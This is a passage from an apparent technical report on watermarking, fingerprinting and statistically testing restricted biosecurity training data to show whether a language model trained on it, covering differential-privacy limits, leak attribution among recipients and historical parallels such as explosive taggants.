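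A judge can also check for a warm key by running the test on models that developers finished before the release, and reject the key if several test positive. Liu and colleagues propose a similar check, in which the judge trains independent models. They warn that an accuser could learn how those models behave and prepare false evidence that passes the check, so the judge should limit the number of claims or make them costly.

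### Keys in reserve

Publicly opening the commitment reveals the key. Any trainer can then find and remove the marked tokens, and anyone can write new text that carries the mark. A positive result is still good evidence against models trained before the disclosure, but it is much weaker evidence against later models.

Testing for some marks can expose them even before a dispute. To test a random string through a company's API, the institute has to send the true string along with the unused ones. If the company searches its training data for all of them, it will find only the true one. Reading mode with a green-list watermark is safer, because the institute sends only the marked text and counts the green tokens on its own computers.

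The institute can prepare for several disputes by dividing its records into parts and marking each part with a different key. It should commit to each key separately, so that opening one commitment doesn't expose the other keys. In the earlier example, one test with a power of 80% needed about 133,000 tokens of notes, so ten keys would require 1.33 million. If the institute divided the original 133,000 tokens among ten keys instead, the expected z-score for each would fall from 4.73 to about 1.5, which is too weak for an accusation.

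A holder with keys in reserve may also be tempted to try them all and report only the strongest result. With ten independent keys, a model that was not trained on the marked data has a 9.6% chance of getting a p-value of 1% or less on at least one. Luan and colleagues warn of the same problem when a tester can choose among several published records. The institute should therefore number its keys, state in the commitments which one it will use first, and count each further key it tries as another test.

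STAMP, a test by Rastogi and colleagues, compares a published text with private rephrasings of it. Once the holder shows the rephrasings to the other side in a dispute, they may end up in training data and stop being a fair comparison. The researchers found that using more than five rephrasings made the test almost no stronger, so a holder could make ten and save five for a second dispute.

A simpler way to keep keys secret is to show them only to an expert whom the court appoints and binds to secrecy. Both sides then have to trust the expert.

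### Detection that keeps the key hidden

Cryptography can replace some of this trust. With a zero-knowledge proof, someone can show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues (2023), in *ZKROWNN*, use these proofs to show that a model contains its owner's watermark. Checking a proof takes less than a second and as little as a few kilobytes of data.

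*PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) applies the idea to watermarks in machine-written text. If the owner publishes the key, others can remove the watermark, but if the owner keeps the key secret, nobody else can check the result. The proof covers each step of detection, including generating random numbers and computing the final sum.

The institute could use a similar proof for a green-list test in reading mode. It would record the model's predictions, count the green tokens with its secret key, and prove that the count is correct for the key it committed to. The rank test would need only one such proof, because the comparison keys don't have to be secret. A judge could draw 999 of them in public and let anyone count the green tokens for each. The company would learn the true key's rank but not which tokens it makes green.

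Luan and colleagues also hide the text from the key holder. The tester scrambles each combination of window and token before sending it. The key holder applies the key to the scrambled data and returns the results, with a proof that it used the key in the published record. The tester unscrambles the results and counts the green tokens. At a stated false-positive rate of one in 100,000, the test flagged six of a million unmarked texts and detected 99.4% of 200-token marked texts.

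This could let a developer have its corpus checked without showing it to the inspectorate. But the developer would learn which tokens are green, and the scrambling would stop the inspectorate from noticing suspicious requests. It would also be slow for a large corpus. The calculation took 62 milliseconds for 500 tokens on a desktop computer, so 15 trillion tokens would take about 59 years on the same machine. The data exchanged was about 13.5 times the size of the text.

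*DHMark* (2026) distinguishes public detection, where anyone can run the test, from public verifiability, where anyone can check the evidence but only the issuer can create valid marks. It uses a public registry for these checks. Even public verifiability would reveal too much if a dishonest trainer could use it to find marked files. The institute needs to let anyone check the result of a particular test on a model without letting anyone use the test to search a corpus.

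These systems were built for watermarks in machine-written text or in a model that its owner trained. Luan and colleagues explicitly exclude dataset watermarks, and no known experiment has combined a hidden-key proof with a test for marked training data.

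## Why a model can keep the content without the mark

A company that trains on the institute's notes wants a model that can answer questions about viruses, and the mark can't help with that. The test is valid only if the institute draws its key at random, without regard to the measurements, so the mark carries no information about the content. For example, learning which synonym the key makes more common after "route of" doesn't help anyone understand how the virus spreads.

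If the institute had drawn a different key, it would have released the same measurements in slightly different words, and a model trained on that version could have answered questions about viruses just as well. A model that learned the measurements but not the mark would therefore be as useful to the company as one that learned both.

The institute can't avoid this by choosing a mark that every good model has to learn. If the mark were a true and important fact about a virus, a good model trained only on public sources would know it too, and the test would flag a company that never used the institute's data. A fact that only the institute has measured would be less likely to appear in public sources, but another laboratory could measure it later, and nobody could calculate the probability of that in advance.

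A model can learn the mark even if it doesn't need the mark to keep the content. Ordinary training rewards predicting every token correctly, including the tokens that depend on the key, so a model that trains on the marked text often enough learns some of the mark.

### Invented facts

This argument is weakest for marks that consist of meaning, such as an invented recipe for Heritage Pie. A model learns an invented fact the same way it learns a real one, and a company can't easily filter it out by its form.

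But nothing else in the training data depends on the recipe, because Cui and colleagues chose the pie's country and ingredients at random. A model can therefore lack this fact and still answer every real question about Argentina correctly. When the researchers enlarged the training set from 100 million tokens to a billion, the mark weakened, although the model had more real text to learn from.

The company doesn't know which facts are invented, so if it makes its model worse at learning rare facts in general, the model will lose real ones too.

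### When a model has to learn irrelevant details

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) shows that this difficulty can be unavoidable. It describes simplified prediction tasks in which every sufficiently accurate model has to encode a large amount of irrelevant information about its training examples, however it is trained.

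Suppose each record uses 1,000 yes-or-no entries to describe a virus. Viruses of the same family agree on 30 of these, and the other 970 vary at random. One record doesn't show which 30 entries the family shares. A model that has trained on only one record from the family must therefore compare a new record with most of the old one to recognise another member, which requires storing many irrelevant entries, perhaps including a mark. If the model trains on a second record from the family, about half of the 970 entries will differ from the first, and it can discard those.

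Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, calculated how quickly the need to memorise declines. In a task like the one above, the minimum amount of memorisation falls to roughly a quarter with each further example, as long as there are only a few examples. In a similar task with numerical measurements, doubling the number of examples only halves the minimum.

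This suggests that losing a mark matters most in records that resemble little else in the training data, such as the only two genomes of a newly discovered virus. A mark that repeats in every record of a family might also look like one of the 30 entries that matter, until the model trains on unmarked records of the same family.

These results don't guarantee that a tester can detect a mark. They measure how much information a model contains, and the tester may have no practical way to extract it. They also assume that the training process can't distinguish relevant details from irrelevant ones, but a company that recognises the mark can delete it before training.

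### The limit from differential privacy

Some training methods limit what a model can learn from any one record. Differential privacy, which developers use to protect personal data, guarantees such a limit mathematically. The training program caps how much each record can adjust the weights and adds random noise to the combined adjustment. A smaller value of the parameter ε means a stronger guarantee.

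The guarantee applies to any two training sets that differ in one record, and to any group of possible finished models. The probability that training produces a model in that group is at most e^ε times as high with one training set as with the other, where e is about 2.718.

This limits every test for a mark. A test divides all possible models into those it flags and those it doesn't. If the marked record isn't in the training set, the probability of ending up with a flagged model is the false-positive rate, *a*. Including the record can multiply this probability by at most e^ε, so

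power ≤ e^ε · *a*

Wasserman and Zhou (2008), in *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy*, proved that this limit applies even to a tester who knows exactly how the protection works. With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, even the best test detects the marked record at most 2.7% of the time.

The institute can improve its chances by marking more records. Each marked record can multiply the probability by at most e^ε, so with *k* marked records the limit rises to e^(*k*ε) · *a*. The table shows the limits for ε = 1, at a false-positive rate of 1% and at the stricter threshold for testing 200 models.

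| Marked records | Highest possible power, *a* = 1% | Highest possible power, *a* = 0.005% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 55% | 0.3% |
| 5 | No limit from the formula | 0.7% |
| 9 | No limit from the formula | 41% |
| 10 | No limit from the formula | No limit from the formula |

The protection therefore depends heavily on what counts as one record. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with a billion weights, trained with differential privacy throughout its main run. Its guarantee, with ε at most 2, covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, and repeated sequences count separately. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the formula limits a test's power to 7.4% for one marked sequence and 55% for two, but gives no limit for three. The institute's 133,000 tokens of notes would fill about 130 sequences.

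A company could instead treat everything from one data holder as a single record. The limit would then stay at e^ε · *a* no matter how many notes the institute marked.

A test may fail even when the formula gives no limit, because the formula describes the worst case. In *That which we call private*, Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) trained simple classifiers with different amounts of noise and tried to identify which records they had trained on, at a false-positive rate of 5%. With ε = 1, the formula allows a power of up to 13.6%, but they identified only 5.6% of the records. With ε = 10, the formula gives no limit, but they identified only 7.8%.

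The protection made the models less capable. The classifier with ε = 1 reached only 14% of the accuracy of one trained without noise, and the one with ε = 10 reached 71%. Sinha and colleagues gave VaultGemma the beginnings of about a million passages from its training data and found none that it continued correctly or nearly correctly. But it scored 11.2 on a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8 for an ordinary Google model of similar size. The researchers consider VaultGemma about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

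### Content found in one place or in many

Differential privacy limits how well a model can learn a measurement just as it limits how well it can learn a mark, so a company can't use it to learn the measurement while avoiding the mark. Suppose a measurement appears in only one of the institute's records, and a model trained without that record would guess it correctly 1% of the time. With ε = 1, a model trained with the record can give the correct answer at most 2.7% of the time.

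The formula may impose no limit when the content also appears elsewhere. If a thousand other records support the same conclusion, a model might reach it 90% of the time without the institute's record, and 2.7 times 90% is more than 100%.

*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) uses a study of smoking to distinguish general knowledge from what a person's own record reveals. The study followed volunteers until 1972 and linked smoking to cancer. Its findings suggest that a smoker born after 1972 has a higher risk of cancer, even though that person's record couldn't have been in the study. Differential privacy limits what can be learned from a person's own record while preserving general knowledge like the link between smoking and cancer.

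Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on invented facts such as the capitals of fictional places. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With differential privacy at ε = 30 (a lower ε means stronger privacy), a fact had to appear 60 times per pass for the model to learn it. At ε = 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times in total.

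They also fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training data was collected. Some were about new AI products, so most of their content couldn't have been in that data. Others were about scientific topics that the data had probably covered in part. The table shows the average percentage of factual claims in the articles the model wrote that an automatic checker judged correct.

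| Topic | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | ε = 16 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New AI products | 32.9 | 37.7 | 33.8 | 31.6 |
| Science | 52.1 | 56.1 | 53.6 | 53.5 |

With ε = 8, the gain on AI products disappeared, but about a third of the gain on science remained. These differences are small enough that chance could explain some of them. The result is clearer for articles from GPT-J's original training data, where private fine-tuning made no significant difference.

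A company that trained a model on public virus data and then fine-tuned it privately on the institute's notes could therefore expect the model to keep the public knowledge. The model would probably lose most of the mark, along with much of the knowledge found only in the institute's notes.

### Deliberate suppression

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* that developers can train a student model on a watermarked teacher's outputs, then remove the inherited watermark while keeping much of what the student learned, as measured on general benchmarks.

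Defenders of marking can accept this and still argue for using marks. A company that wants to avoid a mark has to know or suspect that one exists, then use staff time and computing power to remove it. Without the key, it can't easily check whether it has succeeded. If several employees take part, they may leave emails, code and logs that an investigator could find, and one of them might report the company. An email about cleaning the institute's files would be useful evidence even if the cleaning had removed the mark.

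This reply is persuasive for a large company with many employees and regular audits, but less so for a few people working in private. It also doesn't apply when a mark disappears by accident, such as when a middleman paraphrases the notes before selling them. Differential privacy has honest uses, such as protecting patients' privacy, so an inspector can't treat its use as a sign of guilt.

### How to tell whether a mark is costly to lose

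The evidence so far suggests that a model can learn some of the content before a test can detect the mark, as in the single-pass runs of Kirchenbauer and colleagues and the ARC-Challenge results of Sander and colleagues. But in both cases the mark may have been present and too faint for the test to detect, and neither team was trying to suppress it.

A better experiment would use new measurements that appear nowhere else. Researchers would mark them with many random keys and train models on them in different ways. A separate team that knows the marking method but not the keys should train some of the models and try to remove the mark. The researchers would then test each model for the mark and ask it questions that can be answered only from the new measurements. General benchmarks wouldn't be enough, because a model can do well on them using knowledge from other sources.

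If every model that escaped detection also did badly on these questions, that would be good evidence that losing the mark hurts performance on them. A few models that escaped detection and still did well would show that a model can lose the mark without this harm. The researchers should also vary the number of similar records in the training data, since the work of Feldman and colleagues suggests that the harm will be greatest when there are few.

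Even a favourable result would apply only to companies that have no unmarked copy of the measurements.

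## Telling deliberate training from a leak

If the institute's test is positive and chance is no longer a believable explanation, the company's model has trained on something that carried the key. It remains open who put that text in the training data and what they knew. The marked text could have reached the model in at least five ways:

- The company took the restricted file, for example through an employee with approved access.
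- Its web crawler collected a copy that someone else had posted.
- It bought a dataset that contained the file.
- It trained on the output of another model that had trained on the notes, although distillation would probably leave only a faint trace.
- Someone who wanted the company accused put marked text where the company would collect it.

A company can train on another model's output without knowing it. For example, Sander and colleagues mention crowd workers who are paid to write text but have ChatGPT write it. Buying training data that contains such output can be anything from careless to deliberate, depending on what the seller told the buyer.

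### A different key for each recipient

The institute can rule out some of these explanations by giving each of its forty recipients a copy with a different key. If the model shows a trace of group 17's key, the text came from group 17's copy. But group 17 may not have trained the model, or even leaked the file on purpose, since someone could have hacked its computers.

Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Compression to Accountability*, study the case where an authorised user passes data to someone else, who trains on it. They work with distilled datasets, small collections of synthetic images that can train a classifier about as well as a much larger original. Each user's copy carries one marker shared by all users and another specific to that user. To find the leaker, they compare the suspect model's behaviour with that of reference models of known origin and pick the closest match.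 Some reference model will always be the closest, so an accusation would also need a limit on how often the method picks an innocent user.

The institute could also use both a shared key and individual keys, and test the individual keys only if the shared one gives a positive result. It would still have to correct for forty tests, which lowers a significance threshold of 0.01 to 0.00025. Seven of the 12 median p-values that Huang and colleagues reported for their word-pair test would meet that lower threshold.

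### Recipients who pool their copies

Two recipients can compare their copies and alter the text wherever it differs to hide who they are. Boneh and Shaw (1998), in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, addressed this with a fingerprinting code. Each recipient gets a codeword, a series of zeros and ones, and each digit determines a small variation in that recipient's copy. The holder designs the codewords so that a mixture of them still points to someone who took part.

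The method relies on the *marking assumption*: colluders can change a digit only where their copies differ, because they can't find the mark anywhere else. *Robust Fingerprint of Location Trajectories Under Differential Privacy* (2022) gives a small example of the code for four recipients:

| Recipient | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 111 | 111 |
| 2 | 000 | 111 | 111 |
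| 3 | 000 | 000 | 111 |
| 4 | 000 | 000 | 000 |

If a leaked copy contains 001-011-111, the paper's rule accuses recipient 2, because block 2 is the first block with a majority of ones. But recipients 1 and 3 could have made this copy without recipient 2, since their digits differ throughout blocks 1 and 2. If they placed three ones at random in those six positions, the rule would accuse recipient 2 half the time.

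Longer blocks solve this problem if the holder scatters the positions through the file in a secret order. Everyone except recipient 2 has the same digits in block 1 as in block 2, so colluders can't tell the two blocks apart without recipient 2's copy. If each block has 20 positions and the colluders place 20 ones among the 40, the probability that all 20 land in block 2 is about one in 138 billion. A large difference between the blocks is therefore strong evidence against recipient 2.

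The drawback is the length of the code. Boneh and Shaw's code grows with the fourth power of the number of colluders, according to Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*. Tardos (2003) reduced this to the square in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* and proved that, for reasonable error rates, no code can be shorter by more than a constant factor.

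Tardos's code uses more randomness. For each position, the holder draws a secret probability *p*, usually close to 0 or 1, and puts a one in each recipient's copy with that probability. When a copy leaks, the holder scores every recipient by comparing their copy with the leaked one. If *p* is 0.1 at a position where the leaked copy has a one, then in a later version of the scoring, a recipient who also has a one gains √(0.9/0.1) = 3 points, because few others have it. A recipient with a zero loses √(0.1/0.9) = 1/3 of a point.

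An innocent recipient's expected score at this position is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1/3 = 0, and it stays at zero whatever the colluders do, because they haven't seen the innocent recipient's digits. The colluders' own scores tend to rise, since the leaked digits came from their copies. The holder accuses anyone whose total score exceeds a threshold.

The number of digits needed is

length = *A* · *c*² · ln(*n*/ε)

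where *c* is the largest number of colluders the code has to withstand, *n* is the number of recipients and ε is the acceptable probability of accusing anyone innocent. Tardos's original constant *A* was 100. Laarhoven and de Weger (2011), in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes*, proved that 23.79 is enough for any group of two or more, provided that the acceptable probability of catching nobody is at least ε/*n*. For very large groups, the constant falls to about 4.93.

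With forty recipients and ε = 1%, ln(40/0.01) is about 8.29. The table uses *A* = 23.79.

| Colluders | Digits needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 790 |
| 3 | 1,776 |
| 5 | 4,933 |
| 10 | 19,732 |

If nobody colluded, six digits would be enough to number the forty recipients. Lowering ε to one in a million for greater certainty only about doubles the code length for three colluders, to 3,748 digits. Protecting against larger groups lengthens the code much more. Laarhoven and de Weger also count a person with several copies as several colluders, so a researcher who belongs to two approved groups counts as two.

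### How many digits a model can carry

The institute could probably fit 1,776 digits into its 133,000 tokens of notes, with one choice of wording about every 75 tokens. This would help it trace a leaked file, but recovering the digits from a model trained on the file is much harder.

Sander and colleagues hid messages of 8, 16 and 32 binary digits in training text. Their watermark divides the vocabulary into sets at each position, and a digit of the message determines which set gets the bonus. They fine-tuned a model on the marked text and tried to read the message from its answers. They read more digits correctly when more of the training text was marked, and fewer when the message was longer. Eight digits are enough to number 256 recipients, but protecting against two colluding recipients takes 790, far more than they tested.

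The formula for power suggests that a long code would fail because it leaves too few tokens for each digit. Earlier, the institute needed 56,000 scored tokens to detect a one-point preference for green tokens. Dividing those tokens among 1,776 digits leaves about 32 for each. If each digit determines which half of the vocabulary is green, the institute would read it correctly only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

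Misread digits also break the marking assumption, because a misreading can change a digit that is the same in all the colluders' copies. Missing digits cause problems too. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) notes that Tardos's code doesn't tolerate colluders erasing digits, while a later variant does.

An owner can use longer codes by writing them directly into copies of a model. *ZK-Trace* (2026) uses codes of 512 and 2,048 digits to handle two and three colluders, and the marked copies lose about 4.5 to 6 percentage points of accuracy. *BlackCATT* (2026) shows why such codes are needed. Simple marks identified a lone leaker about as well as the paper's own method, but failed to identify the culprits when several participants colluded. The institute can't use either method because it controls only the data and someone else trains the model.

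A data owner can instead test the model for each recipient's whole key, without reading individual digits. *Waterfall* (2024) reports an experiment with up to 100 clients, each with 4,000 scientific abstracts rephrased under the client's own key. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an older model, on all the abstracts together. They prompted it with the beginnings of abstracts and checked its continuations for the matching key. With 100 clients, about 100 prompts were enough for an AUC of 1.

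That is encouraging, but each client's abstracts were about a different topic, while the institute's forty copies would contain the same measurements. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Source Attribution for Large Language Model-Generated Data*, found that identifying the right source gets harder as sources are added. They trained models to include in their output an invisible ten-character code identifying the data provider. Llama 2 produced the correct code 77% of the time with 10 providers, 72% with 25 and 63% with 50. The method also requires the trainer's cooperation, because the trainer has to change how the model predicts these characters.

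Pooling also weakens a test of whole keys. Suppose groups 17 and 23 each supply half the records in a combined file, and a company trains on it. When the institute tests group 17's copy, only half of the records can show a trace, so the expected z-score falls from 4.73 to about 2.4. The p-value is then about 0.009, well above the threshold of 0.00025 for forty keys. The institute might detect the shared key but still be unable to identify either group.

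### Signs of intent

Some patterns in the marks make deliberate use more likely, but each also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Why it suggests intent | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Marks from records that never leaked | A crawler couldn't have collected them | The leak was larger than the institute knew |
| Many keys, in the same proportions as in the original file | The company probably had the whole file, not passages quoted online | A leaked or purchased copy can also be complete |
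| A strong trace | The company may have chosen to train on the file repeatedly | Several websites had copies, or the learning rate was high |
| Access by an employee shortly before training | The company had an opportunity to take the file | The employee used it only for approved research |
| A trace of the secret mark but not of the public string | Someone may have deleted the notice against training | Ordinary processing removed the file's header |

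The strength of the trace is especially hard to interpret. In the fine-tuning experiments by Sander and colleagues, a tenfold higher learning rate strengthened the trace more than three extra passes through the data did. The institute can't work out the number of passes from the p-value unless it knows how the company trained its model.

The proportions of the keys would also be hard to measure. Splitting the notes among ten keys makes each key's trace so weak that random variation would hide whether the model had trained on the whole file or half of it.

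Dates are more useful if the institute changes the key with every release. Suppose a model carries the March key, the company finished collecting its data in May, and the first known public copy appeared in June. The company can't have scraped that copy, but it could have bought the file from a dealer or found an earlier copy that the institute missed.

### A small p-value with uncertain intent

A p-value provides little evidence about intent. In an example with invented numbers, an inspector thinks that if a company trained its model on marked copies at all, there is a 20% chance it did so deliberately and an 80% chance the copies leaked into its training data. The odds of intent are therefore 1 to 4.

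Suppose the test gives a p-value of one in a billion, and a result this strong has a probability of 90% after deliberate training and 60% after training on a leak. The *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly the result favours one explanation over the other, is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. If the odds of deliberate training were 1 to 4 before the test, they are now 1.5 to 4, a probability of about 27%.

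The same result is about 900 million times as likely from a model deliberately trained on the marked data as from one never exposed to the mark. It practically rules out chance but barely helps the inspector tell deliberate training from a leak.

Next, the inspector finds marks from records that aren't known to have leaked. If this happens in 40% of deliberate cases and 10% of leaks, the likelihood ratio is 4, the odds of intent rise to 1.5 to 1, and its probability is 60%. Finally, the inspector finds a log of a company employee copying the file to the training team's server. If such logs turn up in 40% of deliberate cases and 1% of leaks, the odds rise to 60 to 1 and the probability of intent is about 98%.

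The starting estimate matters too. If the inspector had begun at 5% instead of 20%, the two pieces of evidence from the model would have raised the probability only to 24%. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. A strong trace and marks from many parts of the file wouldn't be independent, because both are likely whenever the company has a complete copy, however it got it.

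### Planted marks

Someone who wants to frame a company doesn't need the watermark key. They could post an already marked copy where the company's crawler is likely to find it. They could also frame a research group by stealing and leaking that group's copy. No watermark can prevent this, because the reposted text is genuine.

The institute itself could do the same, since it has every recipient's copy. A dated commitment to the key wouldn't prevent this or the false claims that Liu and colleagues tested. Asymmetric fingerprinting is designed to protect recipients from a dishonest distributor by giving each recipient a marked copy without the distributor learning the full mark. *Communication Optimal Tardos Based Asymmetric Fingerprinting* describes a version for large files that transmits only slightly more data than the file itself.

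The institute can also reserve one key for records it never releases from its trusted research environment. If a model shows that key's watermark, someone must have got marked text out of the environment, which makes an ordinary web leak less likely. A leak is still possible, because an insider could have taken the records out and posted them. The secret key should also stay inside the environment, so that nobody else can use it to write new marked text.

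Regular searches of the web can show when a marked copy became public. Checking one article with the *Waterfall* method takes about 0.035 seconds on a 16-core processor, so checking a billion pages would take 100 such machines about four days. But a false-positive rate of 1% would produce ten million false alarms. The institute should therefore search for pages about its viruses first and check only those for the mark. Altered copies are harder to find. In tests with news articles, the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.951 after translation into Spanish and back, and to 0.881 after paraphrasing.

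When marked text appears in public, the institute should record the date, save the page and stop using that key for new releases. It can still test for the old key in models whose developers finished collecting data before that date. For later models, a positive result may show only that the developer trained on text that anyone could download.

### What a sanction would require

The proof required depends on the sanction. To suspend group 17's access while it investigates, the institute may need only good evidence that the group's copy leaked. A penalty for knowingly using restricted data requires evidence of what the company knew. In many common-law countries, a civil claim must be more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. In the invented example, the evidence from the model alone barely meets the civil standard, and only if the inspector's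 starting estimate is right.

Škorić and colleagues argue that false accusations must be extremely rare, or every accusation becomes doubtful. They worry less about missing a guilty party, because a distributor can collect more evidence from later leaks. The institute may not be able to wait for a second leak of dangerous virus data, but it can use a positive test to justify an inspection before deciding on a penalty. *idSCD* (2026), which describes another way to identify a model's training data, advises treating its results as statistical evidence, not definitive proof, especially in legal and compliance settings.

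An inspector would therefore ask both sides for records:

- **Access logs:** The institute should be able to show who downloaded which copy and when. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend cryptographic signatures to prevent tampering with these logs.
- **Unusual activity:** Bloomfield and colleagues give the examples of a large download a week before someone leaves their job and access from an unexpected country. An alarm from a decoy record would also be relevant.
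- **Data sources:** The company's crawler logs, purchase contracts and file hashes can show where the marked text came from and when it arrived.
- **Training settings:** The number of passes and the learning rate would help explain a strong trace.
- **Filters and messages:** These may show whether an employee saw the public string, and whether they deleted the string or the whole file.

These records can also support an innocent explanation, for example if a crawler log shows that the file came from a public website. That evidence would be stronger if the institute's own searches or a web archive confirmed that the site had the file on that date. The inspector would still have to check whether someone at the company had posted it there.

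## What explosive taggants, map traps and nuclear seals achieved

Inspectors and courts dealt with marked goods long before anyone marked training data. Manufacturers have put coded particles in explosives, publishers have put false entries in maps and directories, and nuclear inspectors have put seals on containers of uranium. Nearly all the evidence on marked training data comes from experiments, so this section looks at how these older schemes worked in practice.

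### Two kinds of mark in explosives

A *detection agent* is a chemical whose vapour lets a machine find a bomb in a suitcase before it explodes. An *identification taggant* is a coded particle that survives the explosion and helps investigators trace the explosive to its manufacturer. Detection agents resemble public canary strings because anyone with the right equipment can look for them and keep the marked item out. Identification taggants are more like the institute's separate keys for its forty recipients.

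ICAO's *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* (1991) made detection agents compulsory in plastic explosives. ICAO, the United Nations civil aviation agency, pressed for the treaty after a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in December 1988. Member states must ban the manufacture, import and export of unmarked plastic explosives. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2010) counted 143 members in a profile with the same title as the treaty.

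The treaty also covers explosives made before it took effect. Each country has three years to use up, destroy, mark or permanently disable its civilian stocks, and 15 years to do the same with military and police stocks that aren't built into weapons. The Biosecurity Data Levels of Bloomfield and colleagues have no such rule for existing data. A deadline would be much harder to enforce for data, because using a file doesn't consume it and nobody can be sure of having found every copy.

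Detection agents can produce false alarms. When Switzerland tried them in one type of commercial explosive, the detectors picked out explosives workers and people taking heart medicine, according to the National Research Council's *Summary of European Site Visit* (1998). The medicine probably set off the detectors because some heart medicines contain nitroglycerin, which is also an explosive. A long random canary string wouldn't turn up by chance.

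### The American trial of taggants

In the late 1970s, the U.S. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) tested identification taggants made by 3M. Each was a tiny plastic chip with coloured layers, and the order of the colours was the code. One layer was magnetic and another glowed under ultraviolet light, which made the chips easier to find in debris. According to the National Academies' *History of Taggant Research and Use*, four manufacturers put them in 6.4 million pounds of explosives, which customers used in ordinary mining and blasting.

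Taggants led investigators to a murder suspect after a bomb in a truck killed Nathan Allen in May 1979. The Fourth Circuit's *United States of America, Appellee, v. James L. Mcfillin, Appellant* (1981) describes how ATF found taggants around the truck. All but one of those it analysed matched an explosive that DuPont had made in West Virginia on 2 December 1978. Part of that batch had gone to a local dealer, whose records showed that he sold two sticks to Allen's relative James McFillin in March.

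The one taggant that didn't match may have come from an earlier batch, since a little of each batch stays in the machinery and gets into the next. ATF therefore used statistics to decide which batch an explosive came from. McFillin argued on appeal that taggants were too new and unreliable to be used as evidence. The court disagreed, noting that the method relied on simple principles and that the sales records supported the result.

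Investigators also had evidence that didn't depend on taggants. McFillin's car contained wires matching those at the scene and a notebook listing Allen's work shifts. McFillin also bought more explosives and gave them to the agents, claiming they were the sticks he had bought in March.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Taggants in Explosives* (1980) found that taggants had played a part in only one case that had reached court. The investigators and prosecutors in that case considered the taggants very helpful. But the National Research Council's *Taggants for Preblast and Postblast Identification of Explosives* (1998) noted that people were still debating how much the taggants had contributed to the conviction of the defendant, McFillin.

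### Why the United States didn't require them

Manufacturers objected that taggants were unsafe, expensive and easy to avoid. The Office of Technology Assessment found no safety problem with taggants in dynamite or black powder, but at high temperatures and concentrations the taggants reacted with one brand of smokeless gunpowder and one material used to set off larger charges. In 1979, an explosives plant in Arkansas blew up and a lawsuit blamed taggants. The parties settled, and the National Research Council couldn't determine whether any taggants had been present in the explosion.

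The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a moderate programme with both kinds of mark would cost about $45 million a year. Marking smaller batches, installing more detectors and including the cheap explosives used in mining would raise the cost to $268 million. The National Research Council later estimated that taggants would add 6% to 11% to the price of a premium dynamite, but at least 60% to the price of a common mining explosive made from ammonium nitrate and fuel oil.

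The third objection led to a disagreement that also matters for marking data. Explosives experts pointed out that a bomber could remove the taggants, steal untagged explosives or make them at home, and manufacturers argued that bombers were likely to do so. Police and experts on terrorism replied that most bombers wouldn't bother. The Office of Technology Assessment sided with the police. It estimated that terrorists carried out only 12% of bombings between 1974 and 1978, and other criminals 11%. The rest were by vandals, experimenters and mentally disturbed people, most of them poorly trained.

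That reasoning may apply to a careless developer who trains on whatever a web crawler collects. It is less reassuring when a company deliberately trains on stolen data, because its engineers are experienced at processing text. The National Research Council thought that removing 3M's chips from an explosive would take significant time and resources. By contrast, a language model could reword the institute's notes within an hour, and the company could keep the original in case the result was poor.

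The cost objection is much weaker for data. A manufacturer has to buy taggants for every pound of explosive, but the institute marks a file once and every copy carries the mark at no extra cost. This ease of copying also makes a mark less useful for tracing. Someone who passes on a stick of dynamite no longer has it, but group 17 can give away its file and still use it, and so can everyone who receives a copy.

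Congress decided against requiring taggants and stopped funding ATF's research on them. In 1998, the National Research Council again advised against a requirement, because the benefits didn't justify the costs at the time. It recommended further research, and tagging some commercial explosives if bombers began using them more often.

It also warned that taggants could turn up in unexpected places. Particles from an explosive used to mine gypsum might survive in wallboard made from it, and investigators might then find them in the ruins of a bombed building. Marked text can spread similarly, for example when someone quotes it on a web page.

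### Switzerland's record

Switzerland has required identification taggants since 1980 and was the only country that required them in 1998, according to the National Academies. At first, each type of explosive needed its own code. Manufacturers couldn't keep track and often ended up with two codes in one product, so after two years the government let them use a single code for everything they made over about six months. The institute could similarly mix up its forty differently marked copies. If a clerk sent group 23 the file meant for group 17, the institute would later accuse the wrong group.

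The National Research Council's account of the site visit gives these figures for bombings between 1984 and 1994:

| | Bombings | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taggants found | 63 | 28 | 44.4% |
| No taggants found | 191 | 31 | 16.2% |

The solved cases add up to 59, but the original table gives a total of 54, so at least one number is wrong. Even if the error is in the first row and police solved only 23 of those cases, the rate would still be 36.5%, more than twice the rate for the other bombings.

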